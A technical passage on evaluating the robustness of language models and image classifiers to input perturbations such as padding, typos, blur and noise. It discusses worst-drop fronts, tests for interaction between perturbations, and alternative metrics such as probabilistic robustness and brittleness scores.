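GPT-5's performance dropped less than Claude's under padding but more under word-level changes, so which model is more robust again depends on the perturbation. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably hurt it, and newer models have since replaced both. In a separate test, Claude reasoned step by step before answering. This raised its accuracy, but its average drop under three word-level perturbations fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

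A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the disruption because it counts any swap, even between models that were almost tied. The correlation between the old and new rankings is more informative. Without worked examples in the prompt, it was 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or newlines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or extra spaces around punctuation.

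Romanou and colleagues checked whether their perturbations left the questions answerable and found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. This check amounts to a yes-or-no fidelity score, so their results give one worst performance drop per group instead of a curve.

*Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) comes closer to a trade-off curve. It studies systems that look up documents before answering, and measures the performance lost and the average similarity in meaning between original and altered queries. Ambiguous rewrites and heavy typos often reduced performance more than redundant wording did, and differences in similarity did not fully explain this. But the ambiguous rewrites came from an instruction to make the query unclear, so some may no longer have had a single correct answer.

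Paraphrases have no natural severity scale, so measured similarity is more useful for them. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models averaged an accuracy of 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase of each question, so later paraphrases were no harder. A tester could add a fidelity axis to such a study by scoring the saved prompts with BERTScore, then draw the curves without running any of the models again.

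### Testing for interaction

Most members of TESTNAV's fronts combine several perturbations, but this doesn't prove that the perturbations interact to do more harm together than their separate effects predict. The sum of their separate effects may be enough to reach the front. To test for interaction, the tester first has to predict what the combination would do if the perturbations didn't interact.

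In *TESTIFAI*, Arif and colleagues predict accuracy under combined perturbations by multiplying the accuracies under each one. In the example, the first classifier has an accuracy of 0.88 under A (blur) and 0.89 under B (noise). The product is 0.783, a drop of 0.117. D, which applies both perturbations, causes a drop of 0.11, close to the prediction, so blur and noise don't seem to interact.

This calculation counts the clean errors twice. The classifier gets 10% of images wrong before any perturbation, and those errors are included in both 0.88 and 0.89. Even if blur and noise were both harmless, the formula would predict an accuracy of 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, a drop of nine points. On *TESTIFAI*'s own benchmarks, it would predict that two harmless perturbations lower accuracy by 1.6 points for the handwritten-digit model, which has a clean accuracy of 98.4%, and by 14.6 points for the driving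 model, which has 82.2%.

A better method multiplies the shares of clean accuracy that survive:

predicted accuracy = 0.90 × (0.88 / 0.90) × (0.89 / 0.90) ≈ 0.870.

The predicted drop is now only 0.030. The observed drop of 0.11 is almost four times as large, which points to a strong interaction.

*TESTIFAI*'s significance test is

χ² = the sum over configurations of (observed accuracy − predicted accuracy)² / (r(1 − r) / N),

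where r is the predicted accuracy and N the number of inputs. With 1,000 images, D alone gives about 0.3 under the first prediction and about 57 under the second. The usual 5% threshold for one configuration is 3.84, so correcting the prediction reverses the result. The test also treats the prediction as exact and the configurations' results as independent, although all of them come from the same images. These simplifications matter little for a value of 57 but could decide a close case.

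Even the corrected formula assumes that blur and noise cause failures independently. Difficult images tend to fail under each, which would make the expected combined drop smaller than 0.030 and the case for interaction stronger. With results saved for each image, the tester can also count the images that pass under blur alone and noise alone but fail when the two are combined. If D was singled out for its large drop, this count is best made on new images.

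The same calculation shows that a place on the front is weak evidence of interaction. Without interaction, G would cause a drop of 0.108 and H a drop of 0.198. D and G would leave the front, but H would stay because no configuration with higher fidelity than H would cause a drop above 0.12.

The way perturbations interact can also depend on their order. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to Qwen3-8B on the MMLU exam questions. Some pairs reduced accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single perturbation, and reversing the order of a pair could change the result substantially.

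### Predicting the combinations

*TESTIFAI*'s main method runs every configuration with one or two active perturbations and trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict whether the model will be right at given severity levels. The forest then estimates accuracy for three or four active perturbations, without assuming that the perturbations affect accuracy independently.

Arif and colleagues tested three perturbation types together, measuring 91 of the 216 configurations and predicting the other 125. Across five benchmarks, more than 90% of the errors over all 216 configurations were within 0.1. They measured no configurations in which all three perturbations were at level 3 or higher, and the error in average accuracy for that region was at most 0.109. Leaving out the 125 configurations reduced the number of model runs by 58%. Also stopping each test once its accuracy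 estimate had settled increased the reduction to between 62% and 83% on four of the benchmarks.

This result is good for average accuracy but less useful for worst drops. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict an accuracy below the lowest one in that data. If a triple lowers accuracy more than every pair, the forest will underestimate its drop. An error of 0.1 is also larger than most gaps between neighbouring members of the example's front. A tester could use the predictions to choose which triples to run, then base the worst-drop curve on measurements alone.

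### What the front omits

The front leaves out dominated configurations, however common they are in practice. E, noise without blur, is missing from the first classifier's front because D dominates it. Suppose a camera works mostly at night, so that 30% of its images match E and only 1% match D. Per 1,000 images, the classifier would lose 27 correct answers to E and about one to D.

The front also leaves out average performance. TESTNAV's front for QQP with BERTScore has 12 members, and it would be the same whether the other 1,284 configurations were all harmless or nearly as harmful as those 12. A tester who can estimate how often each configuration occurs can calculate the expected performance drop from the full table of results, but not from the front.

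The front also doesn't show why performance drops. Llama 3.1 8B's large losses under padding could mean that it misread the questions, or that it understood them but stopped replying with the answer letter the test required. Reading the failed answers would help distinguish the two.

Finally, the curve leaves out everything outside the grid, such as fog if the tester chose only blur and noise, a blur between levels 2 and 3, or the same perturbations in a different order. Arif and colleagues list TESTNAV's predefined perturbation types and levels as a limitation and plan to extend the method to continuous settings.

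Some failures may not belong to any named type of perturbation. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) describes a search through free rewrites of 241 exam questions that a Qwen model had answered correctly. A score based on the model's internal activity ranked 25,691 rewrites before anyone looked at the answers. The score helped find individual rewrites that caused errors, but the search didn't uncover a new reusable type of perturbation. Adding more types to a grid might therefore still miss such failures.

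For these reasons, g(τ) is only a lower bound on the worst possible drop at a given fidelity. Testing more settings can raise it but never lower it. This ignores sampling error, which tends to push the measured value up. Risse and colleagues have the same problem with adversarial attacks, because a stronger attack may find failures that theirs missed.

### Other ways to summarise robustness

Several other summaries cover part of what the front omits. Each answers a different question.

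| Summary | Question |
|---|---|
| Worst-drop curve | How far can performance fall under one tested setting above a given fidelity? |
| Severity curve | How does performance change as one perturbation gets stronger? |
| Mean corruption error | How do a model's errors on a fixed set of perturbations compare with a reference model's? |
| Flip probability | How often does a small change to the input change the prediction? |
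| Probabilistic robustness | How likely is the model to stay correct under a random perturbation? |
| Robustness curve | For what share of inputs can some change of limited size cause an error? |
| Brittleness score | How much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from the perturbations? |

A severity curve can show patterns that the worst drop alone does not. When Romanou and colleagues added more and more typos to a prompt, accuracy fell fairly steadily. Extra spaces and newlines had little or irregular effect, while large numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops.

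Mean corruption error, the ImageNet-C score that sets AlexNet to 100, depends on which perturbation types the benchmark contains. ImageNet-C has four kinds of blur but one brightness change, so blur counts four times as much as brightness. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) measures overlap between perturbations by checking whether networks that resist one also tend to resist another. The worst-drop curve is less sensitive to near-duplicates, because a second blur that does no more harm than the first leaves the worst drop unchanged.

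Hendrycks and Dietterich also introduced flip probability, a metric for sequences of images that change slightly from frame to frame. It compares the prediction for each frame with the prediction for the previous frame, or for the first frame if the perturbation is noise. It doesn't use the correct label, so a model that gives the same wrong answer for every frame gets a perfect score.

Probabilistic robustness does use the correct label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for an input x with label y as

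PR(x, γ) = the probability that the model labels x + u as y,

where u is a random change of size at most γ. If one random change in 1,000 causes an error, PR is 0.999, although a worst-case test would count the input as a failure. Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained models and found that adversarial training usually improved PR more than methods designed for that purpose, at some cost in clean accuracy. PR is the better measure if the tester knows how perturbations vary in use, because it includes the common mild cases that a worst-case measure ignores.

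In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert (2019) proposed plotting robustness against the size of the change instead of fixing one limit. A robustness curve gives the share of inputs for which at least one change of size ε or less leads to a wrong answer. Unlike g(τ), it can use a different change for each input. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images fail only under blur, another 100 fail only under noise, and the classifier gets everything else right. Blur and noise each lower accuracy by 0.10, but the robustness curve reaches 0.20.

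Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use the same name for a plot of error under random noise divided by clean error. They rescale every curve to the same height, which hides how much the error grows, and then compute an index that gives the share of the noise range over which one curve lies below another. The index ranks a cancer-mortality dataset as the most robust of five, although its error doubles at a noise level of about 0.05. The heart-disease dataset ranks fourth, although its error never doubles over the range tested. The index would be more sensible for comparing models, including those whose curves cross, if it were computed on the original curves.

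Romanou and colleagues' brittleness score is the share of the variance in a model's right and wrong answers that is attributed to perturbation rather than to differences between questions. If pᵢ is the share of perturbed versions of question i that the model gets right, the score is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) divided by the total variance. A model that averages 50% scores 0 if it always gets the same half of the questions right, and 1 if it gets every question right in half of its versions. Most of the open-weight models scored around one half, and the two commercial models scored more than a quarter. Each prompt was run only once, so some of the variation attributed to perturbation may be random variation in the answers.
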